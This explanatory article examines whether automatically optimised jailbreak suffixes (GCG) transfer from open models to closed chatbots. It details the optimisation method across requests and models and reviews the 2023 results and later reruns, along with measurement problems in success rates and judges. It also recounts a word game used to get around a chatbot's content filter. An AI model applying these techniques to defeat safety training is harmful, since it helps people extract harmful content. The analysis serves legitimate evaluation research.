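# Do automatically generated jailbreak suffixes transfer between language models?

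## Adversarial suffixes and the claim made in 2023

An adversarial suffix is a short string of text, found by automated search, that a user adds to the end of a request so that a chatbot answers it instead of refusing. Most suffixes look like nonsense, with bits of words, punctuation and code run together. In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that suffixes they had built on freely downloadable models also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, commercial chatbots whose internals they could not see. When a suffix built on one model works on another, researchers say it transfers. Later tests on more models found transfer rates from near zero to above 80%.

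### How chat models learn to refuse

A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). At this stage the model follows instructions poorly, because internet text contains few pairs of instruction and answer, and it reproduces the abuse and bias in that text, as Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) explain in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* Developers therefore train it further, most simply by having it imitate good responses to example requests. If some of the examples are refusals of harmful requests, the model also learns to refuse. A model that learned to refuse only this way is a fine-tuned-only model.

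Larger developers usually add a stage that uses human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare responses, a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chat model learns to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. A model trained for safety by either method is a preference-optimised model. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested suffixes on 13 open models and found that they transferred worst to the three preference-optimised families: Llama 2, Gemma and Starling. Zou and colleagues did most of their optimising on Vicuna, which is fine-tuned-only. Its makers trained the open model LLaMA on responses from ChatGPT.

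In both kinds of model, training makes a refusal the likely continuation of a harmful request, but the model can still produce the harmful text, and some other input may make that text likely again. Such an input is called a jailbreak. People wrote the early ones by hand. One that worked on ChatGPT had the user pose as a researcher who needed examples of what a language model should not say. Handwritten jailbreaks take ingenuity, and providers can often block them once they become known.

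A suffix attack appends an optimised string to an unchanged request. A chat application wraps each message in a template with a system prompt containing the developer's instructions, a marker that opens the user's turn, and another marker after which the model begins its reply. The attacker controls only the text between those two markers. They search for a string that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing to help, because a model that has begun to agree usually goes on to comply. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the 2023 search method, improves the string by swapping one token at a time.

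GCG picks its swaps using gradients, which estimate how each possible swap would change the probability of the agreeable opening. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as Vicuna or Llama 2, which gives them white-box access. Outsiders have only black-box access to a closed model such as GPT-4 or Claude, meaning they can send text and read the response. An attacker who wants to use GCG against a closed model must therefore run the search on a source model whose weights are available, then try the finished suffix on the target model.

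### Two senses of generality

People have called suffixes "universal" in two senses, which are often confused. Cross-prompt universality means that one suffix works on many different requests to the same model. If *f* is the source model, *s* the suffix and *x* a request drawn at random from some collection, then *f* has a high probability of complying with *x* + *s*. Cross-model transfer means that a suffix optimised on one model, or on a set of models, works on a model *g* that played no part in the search. The relevant probability is then that *g* complies with *x* + *s*, with *s* unchanged.

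A suffix can work on many requests without transferring to another model, as experiments on Llama 2 show. Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix on 25 harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter chat model, then added it to 100 requests that the search had not used. The model complied with 84% of them. When Meade and colleagues repeated the experiment with three suffixes, the best one worked on about 60% of the new requests and the average was 38%, so the result depends heavily on the run. Meade and colleagues also tested suffixes optimised on the 7B model on Llama 2's 13B chat model, a larger model from the same developer with the same training recipe. Those suffixes failed, and suffixes from the 13B model failed on the 7B model too.

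The reverse is also possible. A suffix tailored to one request could work for that request on several models. A claim that a suffix is both universal and transferable therefore needs separate evidence for each property.

### Transfer before 2023

The study of transfer began with images. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify it. Many of the other networks tested also misclassified the altered pictures, including some trained on entirely different data, so the paper called such pictures "somewhat universal". Among six small classifiers of handwritten digits, the share of altered images that a second network got wrong ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on which network had produced the images and which one received them.

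Each of those alterations was made for a single picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for one fixed pattern that would change a network's answer on most pictures, a property they called "universal". They tested transfer separately, and called their patterns "doubly universal" because they also generalised, to some extent, across networks. A pattern changed the answer for 78% to 94% of images on the network that produced it, and for 39% to 74% on the five other networks. Transfer between two networks could also be stronger in one direction than in the other. A pattern from VGG-16 fooled GoogLeNet on 56.5% of images, while GoogLeNet's pattern fooled VGG-16 on 39.2%.

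The nearest precedent for the 2023 attack on commercial chatbots is Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They wanted to make a network give a wrong label chosen by the attacker, but images built on one network made another give that label at most 4% of the time. So they optimised each image against four networks at once, on the hypothesis that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. A fifth network, left out of the search, then gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of images. They also sent images to Clarifai.com, a commercial classifier whose model and training data they did not know. The success rate of that attack could be reported as 76%, the share of images built on several networks that drew labels unrelated to their true content, or as 18%, the share that drew labels close to the one the attacker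 wanted.

Attacks on text came later than attacks on images and are harder, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel can. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used gradients to choose replacement tokens as they searched for short strings, which they called triggers, that would produce a chosen error on any input. Three words placed in front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86% to 29%. A trigger found on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 made that model write explicitly racist statements in 63% of samples, and the 345-million-parameter version in 58%. Neither version had been trained to refuse requests, so this was an easier kind of transfer than the one claimed in 2023.

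Triggers transferred less well in their question-answering experiments. A trigger meant to force a false answer to "who" questions worked 48% of the time on its source model and between 4% and 22% of the time on three others. When the team optimised triggers on two copies of the source model, trained from different random starting points, success fell to 34% on the source and rose to between 7% and 34% on the other three. Deleting tokens from a finished trigger always lowered its success on the source model but sometimes raised it on other models, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that triggers "overfit" the model that produced them. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) found similarly uneven transfer in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, which used triggers that read like ordinary English. Phrases optimised on one type of sentiment classifier lowered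 the accuracy of another type by 14 percentage points on positive reviews and 51 points on negative ones.

None of this work had attacked a chatbot trained to refuse. When Carlini and colleagues tried in June 2023, the existing methods mostly failed. They tested two automated attacks that could insert up to 30 tokens into a chat, and counted an attack as successful if the model produced a chosen toxic phrase. The stronger attack succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, which had no safety training, and at most 8% of the time on Vicuna. The weaker one hardly ever succeeded on Vicuna.

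Either Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak. To find out, Carlini and colleagues built test cases on GPT-2 for which brute-force search had already found an input that produced the wanted output. The stronger attack solved 11% of them, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. When an attack misses most of the solutions known to exist, its failure against a model doesn't prove that the model is safe. They also reported that altered images made models that accept pictures produce arbitrary toxic text every time, and therefore conjectured that a better text attack might do the same to text-only models.

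### The July 2023 claim and its disclosure

The better attack arrived a month later, and two of the people who had made the conjecture, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, were among its authors. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on many requests and several open models together, chiefly two sizes of Vicuna, and reported that the results also worked on requests and models outside the search. In the caption to the paper's opening figure, they write that one prompt "consistently circumvents the alignment of state-of-the-art commercial models". In the abstract, they more cautiously call the prompts "highly transferable" and add that success was much higher against the GPT models, possibly because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. The reported success rates range from about 2% on Claude 2 to more than 80% on GPT-3.5, which is hard to reconcile with "consistently".

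Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They then released the method and the code, reasoning that the techniques were simple enough for any determined group to find. On the paper's project page, they warned that some of the exact strings would probably stop working after a while, since the companies now knew about them. They were more worried about the method, which could generate a practically unlimited number of new strings.

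Transfer made these suffixes a problem for closed systems. A company that keeps its weights private denies outsiders the gradients that GCG needs, which would be a defence against this kind of search if suffixes never transferred. If they do transfer, an attacker can do all the computation on a downloaded model and then only needs to paste the result into a chat window. Wallace and colleagues made the same point in 2019 and added that one person can find a trigger and pass it to people with no technical skill. Meade and colleagues noted that reliable transfer would also mean a relatively small amount of computing could produce attacks on both open and proprietary models.

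### What goes into a transfer rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which a judge decides that the model complied. The judge may be a person, a classifier or a simple rule. The ASR for a transferred suffix depends on the experimenters' choices as well as on the suffix and the target model.

Some of these concern the optimisation: which source models are used and how many, how many requests are included, and how long the search runs. A longer search does not always improve transfer. In one run on four source models, Zou and colleagues found that success against black-box targets rose during the first half and then fell, although the suffix did not get worse on the source models. They took this as a sign of overfitting.

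The measured attack success rate (ASR) also depends on how successes are counted. A rule that counts every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success will include some replies that a stricter judge would reject. Some models also comply with harmful requests when no suffix is added. Meade and colleagues found that the open model Koala-7B did so for 32% of one set of requests, so if a suffix brought the ASR on that set to 50%, it would have added only 18 percentage points. They report this difference as ΔASR and set negative values to zero. An experimenter who tests several suffixes must also decide how to combine the results. Suppose that three suffixes each break a different third of the requests. Their average ASR is 33%, but an any-success count, which treats a request as broken if at least one suffix works, gives 100%.

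Whether a suffix works also depends on the target model and the date of the test. Closed models are released in dated snapshots, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, and a result for one snapshot need not hold for the next. Meade and colleagues reported results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but drew little from them, because the provider might have patched the models without announcing it and outsiders did not know what filters or system prompts were in use. A suffix that fails on a closed model may never have worked on it, or may have worked until the provider trained the model against it. Results can also depend on how the model is accessed. In 2023 Claude's chat website appeared to screen messages with a content filter that its API lacked, so the same suffix could face different defences on each.

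## How a suffix is optimised on several requests and models

GCG turns the search for a suffix into a minimisation problem. The quantity to minimise, the loss, measures how unlikely the source model is to begin its reply with a chosen phrase. Zou and colleagues chose "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. If *x* is the request, *s* the suffix and *y* this opening, the loss is

*L*(*s*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x* + *s*)

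where *p* is the probability that the model produces *y* after reading the request and the suffix inside its chat template. A model writes one token at a time, so *p* is the product of the probabilities of the opening's tokens, each given the ones before it. By this formula, with natural logarithms, a loss of 2.0 means that the model would produce exactly that opening about 14% of the time, and a loss of 0.1 means about 90%.

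The length of the target opening is a compromise between a single word and a complete answer. Using a complete answer would tie the search to one wording when many others would do, and the suffix would suit only that request. If the target were only "Sure", the search might find a suffix that changes the subject, because a model told to forget the request and tell a joke would also begin with "Sure". Restating the request in the target makes this less likely.

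### The search on one request

An attacker can change a suffix only by replacing whole tokens, and there are too many possible replacements to try them all. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix has about 640,000 possible single-token replacements. GCG uses gradients to shortlist replacements, then computes the exact loss for some of them.

To make the shortlist, GCG represents each token of the suffix as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the token in use and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The model's arithmetic also works for values between 0 and 1, so the loss has a gradient with respect to the vector. Each entry of the gradient estimates how the loss would change if the suffix moved slightly towards the corresponding token. For every position, GCG keeps the tokens with the most negative entries, since these have the largest estimated fall in the loss.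 Zou and colleagues kept 256 per position, or 5,120 possible swaps for a 20-token suffix.

These estimates are rough because the gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, while a swap replaces the whole token. GCG therefore draws a batch of swaps at random from the shortlist (512 in the 2023 experiments), runs the model on each resulting suffix and computes its exact loss. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix, and the cycle repeats, typically 500 times. The method is greedy because it picks the best candidate at each step without considering later steps. In the published algorithm, that candidate replaces the current suffix even if its loss is higher than the current one, so the loss can rise between steps.

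Most of this procedure comes from AutoPrompt, a method published in 2020. AutoPrompt also makes a shortlist from gradients and tests candidates exactly, but it first chooses one position in the string and tests the whole batch there. GCG spreads the batch over all positions. Zou and colleagues compared the two methods, with the same number of evaluations, on making models output an exact harmful string. GCG succeeded on 88% of strings with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, while AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% and 3%. The gap was smaller when any compliant answer counted. Suffixes tailored to single requests then worked 99% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 56% on Llama-2-7B-Chat with GCG, and 95% and 45% with AutoPrompt.

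### One suffix for many requests

A suffix optimised on one request sometimes works on others by luck. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) measured how often this happens. They optimised each of 1,200 suffixes on a single request, using Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and then tried each suffix on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on at least 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

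To get cross-prompt universality on purpose, Zou and colleagues minimised the sum of the losses over many requests:

*L*(*s*) = Σⱼ −log *p*(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ + *s*)

Each request *x*ⱼ has its own opening *y*ⱼ, but all the requests share one suffix. The search sums the gradients across requests to make the shortlist, then sums the exact losses to choose among the candidates. Zou and colleagues clipped each gradient to unit norm before summing, so that one request with a very steep gradient would not dominate the shortlist. They did not clip the losses, so a request where the suffix works poorly can still strongly affect the final choice.

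The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the requests so far. They found that this gave better results than starting with the full set. A search that gets stuck on an early request therefore never reaches the later ones.

Optimising on 25 requests produced a suffix for Vicuna-7B that worked on 98% of 100 held-out requests, and one for Llama-2-7B-Chat that worked on 84%. The rates on the original 25 requests were 100% and 88%, so the suffixes worked almost as well on new requests. Each suffix was tested only on the model it was optimised for, so these results are evidence that suffixes can work across requests, but they provide no evidence that suffixes transfer between models.

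How strongly they support it depends partly on how much the held-out requests differed from those used in the search. Both sets came from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues wrote for their paper, and Meade and colleagues point out that 25 of its requests contain the word "bomb". A suffix that works on one of those is more likely to work on another. Meade and colleagues used a more varied subset of 50 requests, and then tried suffixes for fine-tuned-only models on five separate collections of unsafe instructions. A suffix that worked on the requests in its own search usually worked on the other collections too, so similarity between requests can't fully explain the results, at least for such models.

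Later reruns got similar results on Vicuna but very different ones on Llama 2. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) repeated the 25-request search and tested the suffixes on 30 other requests. Vicuna-7B complied with 93% of these and Llama-2-7B-Chat with only 23%. On a further 100 requests, more than half chosen because they had resisted earlier attacks, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 39%. *AttnGCG* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2024), however, reported 87% for the same model with ordinary GCG. With the same method, its results on seven open models ranged from 55% on Llama-3-8B to 96% on Mistral-7B.

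Some of the disagreement comes from the judges. Wang and colleagues got their 87% with GPT-4 as the judge, while a rule that looks for refusal phrases gave 99% on the same replies. Some must also come from luck in the search, since suffixes from separate runs differ a great deal. But the gap for Llama-2-13B-Chat is hard to explain. Wang and colleagues found that one suffix worked on 81% of held-out requests, whereas three suffixes from Meade and colleagues raised the success rate by an average of 4 percentage points, even though the AdvBench requests they were tested on included the ones used in the search. Meade and colleagues used more varied requests and generated only 64 tokens of each reply, which would lower their figure, but probably not by enough to explain a difference of more than 70 points.

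A shared suffix can succeed more often than one tailored to each request. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zou and colleagues reported success rates of 56% with tailored suffixes and 84% with a shared one. Wang and colleagues averaged 64% with tailored suffixes and 80% with shared ones over seven models, and the shared suffix did no worse on any of them. These comparisons are loose because the two kinds of suffix were tested on different samples of requests. Liao and Sun tested both kinds on the same 30 requests, and the rates were 20% with tailored suffixes and 23% with a shared one. If the advantage is real, a likely reason is that the sum penalises swaps that raise the probability of one particular opening without making the model more likely to comply in general.

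Summing the losses also works without gradients. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024) built suffixes one token at a time. They drew candidates from the model's predictions and kept those with the lowest summed loss over ten requests. The suffixes worked for 84% of 80 new requests on Vicuna-7B and 68% on Vicuna-13B.

### Several models at once

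To make a suffix transfer, Zou and colleagues added a second sum, over source models. The search then minimises the total loss over every pairing of a model with a request. In a small example with one request and two models, both models start with a loss of 2.0, and the batch contains two candidate swaps.

| | Loss on model 1 | Loss on model 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current suffix | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
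| Swap A | 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Swap B | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

A search on model 1 alone picks swap A, which raises the probability of the agreeable opening from about 14% to 41% on that model but lowers it to 9% on model 2. The joint search picks swap B, which gives probabilities of 22% on model 1 and 25% on model 2. After hundreds of steps, the search on model 1 alone may produce a suffix that exploits properties specific to that model, while the joint search tends to keep swaps that work on both.

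The joint search doesn't require every model to improve. If swap A had brought model 1 down to 0.4, its total would have been 2.8 and the joint search would have chosen it too, even though model 2 would have ended up worse than at the start. The total also covers only the models in the search. A suffix that works on several models is expected to work on another, the same hypothesis that Liu and colleagues tested on image classifiers in 2016, but only a trial on the other model can confirm it.

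Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, and a third on those two models plus Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B, which are also open chat models. With 25 requests and four models, scoring each candidate suffix means summing up to 100 losses, so a batch of 512 candidates can require over 50,000 loss evaluations at every step.

Vicuna and Guanaco both descend from LLaMA and share its tokenizer, which the method depends on. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each token a number. When two models share a tokenizer, entry 500 of the gradient refers to the same token in both, so the search can add the two gradients entry by entry. With different tokenizers, entry 500 may refer to unrelated tokens, the gradients may differ in length, and the same suffix may occupy 20 positions in one model and 27 in the other. Meade and colleagues wanted to combine preference-optimised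 models. They could optimise on two sizes of Llama 2 together but could not add Gemma or Starling, which use other tokenizers.

The published joint search runs on models that are often closely related. This weakens the reasoning behind it, because a suffix that works on four models derived from LLaMA may exploit something they all inherited.

The limit applies only to the search, which relies on gradients. The finished suffix is ordinary text that anyone can paste into any chatbot, which will split it with its own tokenizer. Zou and colleagues reported that some suffixes worked even on models that use completely different tokens for the same text.

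Converting tokens to text can also cause problems on the source model. The search works with token numbers, and when someone converts its result to text and feeds it back in, the tokenizer may split the text differently and give the model different tokens from those the search tested. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG to a related attack, which plants instructions in emails or web pages for an AI agent to read. To avoid this mismatch, they rejected every candidate whose tokens changed when converted to text and back.

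A joint search can also fail on the models it uses. Meade and colleagues optimised three suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat together, and two of them drew no harmful replies from either model. If such a suffix also fails on a third model, that is little evidence about transfer, because the search never found a working jailbreak to transfer.

### Overfitting to the source

The search ranks suffixes by their loss, but a suffix with a lower loss isn't always better, even on the source model. Liao and Sun found that some low-loss suffixes failed because the first token of the opening was still improbable. Suppose the opening has ten tokens. With one suffix, the first token has a probability of 20% and the other nine have 99% each, so the loss is 1.7. With another suffix, each of the ten tokens has a probability of 80%, so the loss is 2.2. GCG ranks the first suffix higher. But if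 the model always writes its most likely next token, it will write the whole opening with the second suffix, whereas with the first it may begin with "Sorry" and refuse.

Liao and Sun then tested the candidates that GCG had not selected. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the lowest-loss suffix from each search worked for 20% of requests, but at least one candidate from the search worked for 77%. The second figure counts a request as a success if any of its many thousands of candidates worked, so it overstates what an attacker could expect from a single candidate. It does show that many working suffixes had higher losses than the one GCG selected.

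The loss is an even less reliable guide to how well a suffix works on other models. In Zou and colleagues' run on two Vicuna and two Guanaco models, transfer rose and then fell as the loss was levelling off. Once the source models give the agreeable opening, lowering the loss further only makes its exact words more probable, and the swaps that achieve this may rely on quirks that other models lack. Even so, for their main transfer tests Zou and colleagues used the suffix with the lowest loss after 500 steps, which was probably not the most transferable one. They published this curve for only one run, so transfer could well peak at a different point in another.

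A search can also overfit to its requests. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) report evidence of this in an appendix to *AnchorRep*, a paper about a defence against transferred suffixes. They took 15 suffixes, each optimised on a single request to one of five source models, and added them to 29 other requests to Mistral-7B. Suffixes with a loss of 1.5 or more worked 71.3% of the time, and those with lower losses worked 46.3% of the time. The best suffix had a loss of 2.04 and worked on 93.1% of the requests. Wertheizer and colleagues suggest that heavy optimisation fits a suffix to the words of its original request, while a less optimised suffix keeps a more general effect.

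The result is striking, but the experiment is too small to be strong evidence. The average over all 15 suffixes was 51.3%, so about three of them must have had high losses. One of those three was the suffix that reached 93.1%, and the other two average about 60%. The suffixes also came from different source models, and a loss of 2 may mean something quite different on a model that resists attack than on one that is easy to attack. Mistral-7B was itself one of the five source models, so the test mixes transfer to new requests with transfer between models.

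Mistral-7B is also an awkward target for such a test, because it often complies without any suffix. It did so for 43% of the requests that Sadasivan and colleagues tried, although they generously counted a request as broken if any of five replies lacked a refusal phrase. Wertheizer and colleagues report raw success rates, which may include requests that the model would have complied with anyway. Subtracting 43 points would not reliably correct for this, because they used a different judge and different requests.

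A second experiment in the same appendix points slightly the other way. Wertheizer and colleagues optimised suffixes on Mistral-7B for ten requests, stopped the searches at various points and tried the resulting suffixes on eight new requests. Between step 10 and step 500, the average loss fell from 2.94 to 1.06 and the success rate rose from 30% to 36%, a difference of five replies out of 80 trials at each stage. In the main text they describe success as varying little with the loss, which fits the two experiments taken together better than the contrast between 71.3% and 46.3% does. They could not settle the matter on Llama-3-8B or Vicuna-7B because suffixes from other requests worked less than 1% of the time on those models.

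## What the 2023 transfer tests measured and how they counted success

For their tests on commercial chatbots, Zou and colleagues used the two suffixes from the Vicuna searches and the third from the search that also included Guanaco. They added each to 388 requests that the searches had not used and sent the combined prompts to five closed models: GPT-3.5 (the snapshot gpt-3.5-turbo-0301), GPT-4 (gpt-4-0314), Google's PaLM-2, and two Anthropic models they call Claude 1 and Claude 2. Their Claude 1 was claude-instant-1, a lighter model Anthropic offered alongside the full-sized Claude.

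The tests also included two baselines. In the first, the model received only the request. In the second, the request came with a plain English instruction to start the reply with "Sure, here's". The second baseline shows how often an attacker succeeds just by asking for that opening.

| Attack success rate (%) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
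| Request + "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| At least one of these strings works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

On four of the five models, the suffixes succeeded far more often than the baselines. Claude 1 and PaLM-2 never complied with a baseline request, but each complied with more than a third of the requests that carried the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix. On GPT-4, the better Vicuna suffix had a ΔASR of 26.5 percentage points and beat the plain instruction by 21 points. Claude 2 was the exception, with the most successful single string working on 7 of the 388 requests.

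Many of the AdvBench requests ask for the same thing in different words. Zou and colleagues wrote 50 by hand and had an uncensored Vicuna model generate more from those examples. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, counted only 58 distinct requests in the whole collection. The searches used 25 requests, so many of the 388 test requests probably repeat one of those. The repetition also makes the percentages less precise. For a rate near 47%, the sampling error would be about 5 points either way with 388 independent requests, but about 13 with 58. Small differences between rows, such as 34.5% and 29.1% on GPT-4, probably mean little.

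### From single suffixes to the headline figures

People usually quote the figures in the last row. A bar chart in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, the slides of a talk by the 2023 team (Wang, Zou and colleagues), compares them with the rates for the request alone. Several choices make these figures differ from the success rate of an ordinary suffix.

The Vicuna row gives only the result of the better of the two suffixes. Zou and colleagues don't report the other result, so the average for a Vicuna suffix could be a good deal lower. For the open target models, they describe the main bars as the best of three suffixes in the text but as the average in the caption, so it's unclear which they plotted.

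Adding the Guanaco models to the search seems to have raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, while the rate on GPT-4 fell slightly. These results don't establish that more source models make a suffix transfer better, because the row with Guanaco is based on one suffix from one search, and suffixes from separate searches on the same models can differ just as much.

Zou and colleagues then joined the three suffixes into one long string. This raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6%, but on GPT-4 and PaLM-2 the long string did worse than either of the single suffixes in the table. They explain that GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the longer input and asked the user to clarify it.

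The last row reports what Zou and colleagues call an ensemble. For each request, they tried the three short suffixes and the long one until one worked, and recorded a failure only if all four failed. On GPT-4, this gave a success rate of 46.9%, compared with 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% without the ensemble.

If the three reported strings had succeeded independently of one another, all three would have failed on 0.655 × 0.709 × 0.758, or about 35%, of the requests. The any-success count would then have been about 65%, and the unreported Vicuna suffix could only have raised it. In fact, all four attempts failed on 53% of the requests. The count was lower than 65% because the strings tended to fail on the same requests, though some overlap is unavoidable since the long string contains the short ones. An attacker whose first suffix fails on GPT-4 can therefore expect the next one to succeed less often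 than its overall rate suggests.

Claude 1 shows a similar pattern. Independent successes would give about 63%, but the reported figure is 47.9%. For PaLM-2, the expected figure is also 63%, but the reported figure is 66.0%, so there is no sign that particular requests resisted every string. The different kind of test used for PaLM-2 may explain this.

Zou and colleagues set the GPT and Claude models to temperature 0, at which a model always writes its most likely next token and should answer the same input in the same way. For PaLM-2 they kept the default settings, which make replies vary, because they found that harmful replies were more likely that way. They sampled eight replies and counted a success if any of them complied. When a model complies with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is

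1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each attempt had a 5.4% chance of success, eight attempts would give a success rate of 36.1%, which is PaLM-2's rate with the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix. Requests differ in difficulty, so 5.4% is not an estimate of how often PaLM-2 complied, but a single reply would still have given a lower figure than eight. In the last row, four strings with eight replies each gave PaLM-2 up to 32 chances to comply with each request, while GPT-4 had four, so the gap between PaLM-2's 66.0% and GPT-4's 46.9% is not evidence that suffixes transferred better to PaLM-2.

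Unequal numbers of attempts have also put GCG at a disadvantage. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack on Llama-2-13B-Chat and 31% for GCG. The new attack sampled 392 replies to each request, while GCG sampled only one. A model that complied with a request 1% of the time would have a 98% chance of complying at least once in 392 attempts.

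An any-success count reasonably measures what a persistent attacker can do, because trying four suffixes takes little effort and the attacker can see which one worked. The success rates for single suffixes, which are close to 30% on GPT-4, are a better measure of how often a suffix transfers.

Zou and colleagues also report different success rates in different parts of the paper. The introduction gives rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The overview of results gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and the table gives 86.6% and 46.9%. They don't explain the differences, which may come from separate runs. The differences hardly matter for GPT-3.5, but a reader could conclude from the introduction or overview that the attack worked on most requests to GPT-4, while the table shows a rate below half. The slides use the figures from the table.

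### The Claude 2 example

The paper's opening figure shows ChatGPT, Claude 2, Bard and Llama 2 all complying with the same harmful request. The any-success count for Claude 2 was 2.1%, or 8 of 388 requests, so the Claude 2 example is far from typical. It also required the researchers to have Claude 2 play a simple word game that set up substitutes for key terms before they sent the request with the suffix.

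Zou and colleagues disclose this step and explain that the game seemed to get around the content filter on Claude's chat website. They think an attacker could automate it, and they may be right, but the example shows only that a suffix can contribute to a jailbreak of Claude 2 when a person helps, which is a weaker result than transfer. In the caption, they also credit "a single adversarial prompt" for all four chatbots, but the full transcripts in the appendix show a different suffix for each of ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2.

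In a second manual experiment, on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers took the requests on which the suffixes had failed and spent up to 30 seconds rewording each. Nearly all of the reworded requests then worked. Zou and colleagues rightly left this result out of the table, since it tested a suffix combined with human editing. But it suggests that some of the failures depended more on the wording of the request than on its subject.

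### Deciding what counts as compliance

Every rate in the table also depends on how the replies were judged. Zou and colleagues define success as a reasonable attempt at carrying out the request, and write that judging this "may involve human judgment". Mazeika and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2023 paper, describe its method as phrase matching, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The two descriptions are compatible if people checked some of the automatic decisions, but it is unclear how many they checked for the closed models.

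Phrase matching became common because it is easy. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) lists 18 phrases that it attributes to the 2023 paper, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". The list also contains "As an" and "I do not", which appear in many ordinary answers. That version of the rule counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a listed phrase anywhere. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, describes early studies as checking only how the reply began, which can give a different result for the same reply.

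People or other models can judge the replies instead. People are slow and expensive, and they need an agreed definition of success. To use a model, researchers can train a classifier on labelled replies or give a general-purpose model written instructions. Some instructions require a yes or no answer, while others include a scoring scheme, such as the one in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). That scheme gives a refusal 0 and scores any other reply between 0 and 1 by averaging ratings of how specific and how convincing it is.

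An invented example shows how two judges can disagree. Suppose that a suffix draws the following ten replies from a model.

| Number of replies | What the model wrote | Phrase matching | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A refusal containing "I cannot" | Failure | Failure |
| 1 | A refusal in words that are not on the list | Success | Failure |
| 1 | A question about what the user meant | Success | Failure |
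| 2 | Fragments of the request mixed with stray code | Success | Failure |
| 2 | A full answer | Success | Success |
| 1 | A full answer that ends with a warning beginning "As an AI" | Failure | Success |

Phrase matching gives an ASR of 60%, and the careful reader gives 30%. Phrase matching was wrong on five of the ten replies, counting four failures as successes and missing one real success. These errors partly cancelled out, so the gap between the two rates understates how often phrase matching was wrong.

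Chouldechova and colleagues express the relationship as a formula. If *α* is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports is, on average,

TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. In the example, the TPR is 2/3 and the FPR is 4/7, so the formula correctly gives 2/3 × 0.3 + 4/7 × 0.7 = 0.6.

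The formula matters for transfer because both error rates can vary between target models, so two models with the same true success rate can get different ASRs, even from the same judge. Chouldechova and colleagues mention Claude 2.1, whose safe responses were unusual. A rule-based judge and GPT-4 both often misclassified those responses as compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. The researchers also suspect that nonsense suffixes cause more confused replies than other jailbreaks, and so produce more false positives.

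### The effect of reply length

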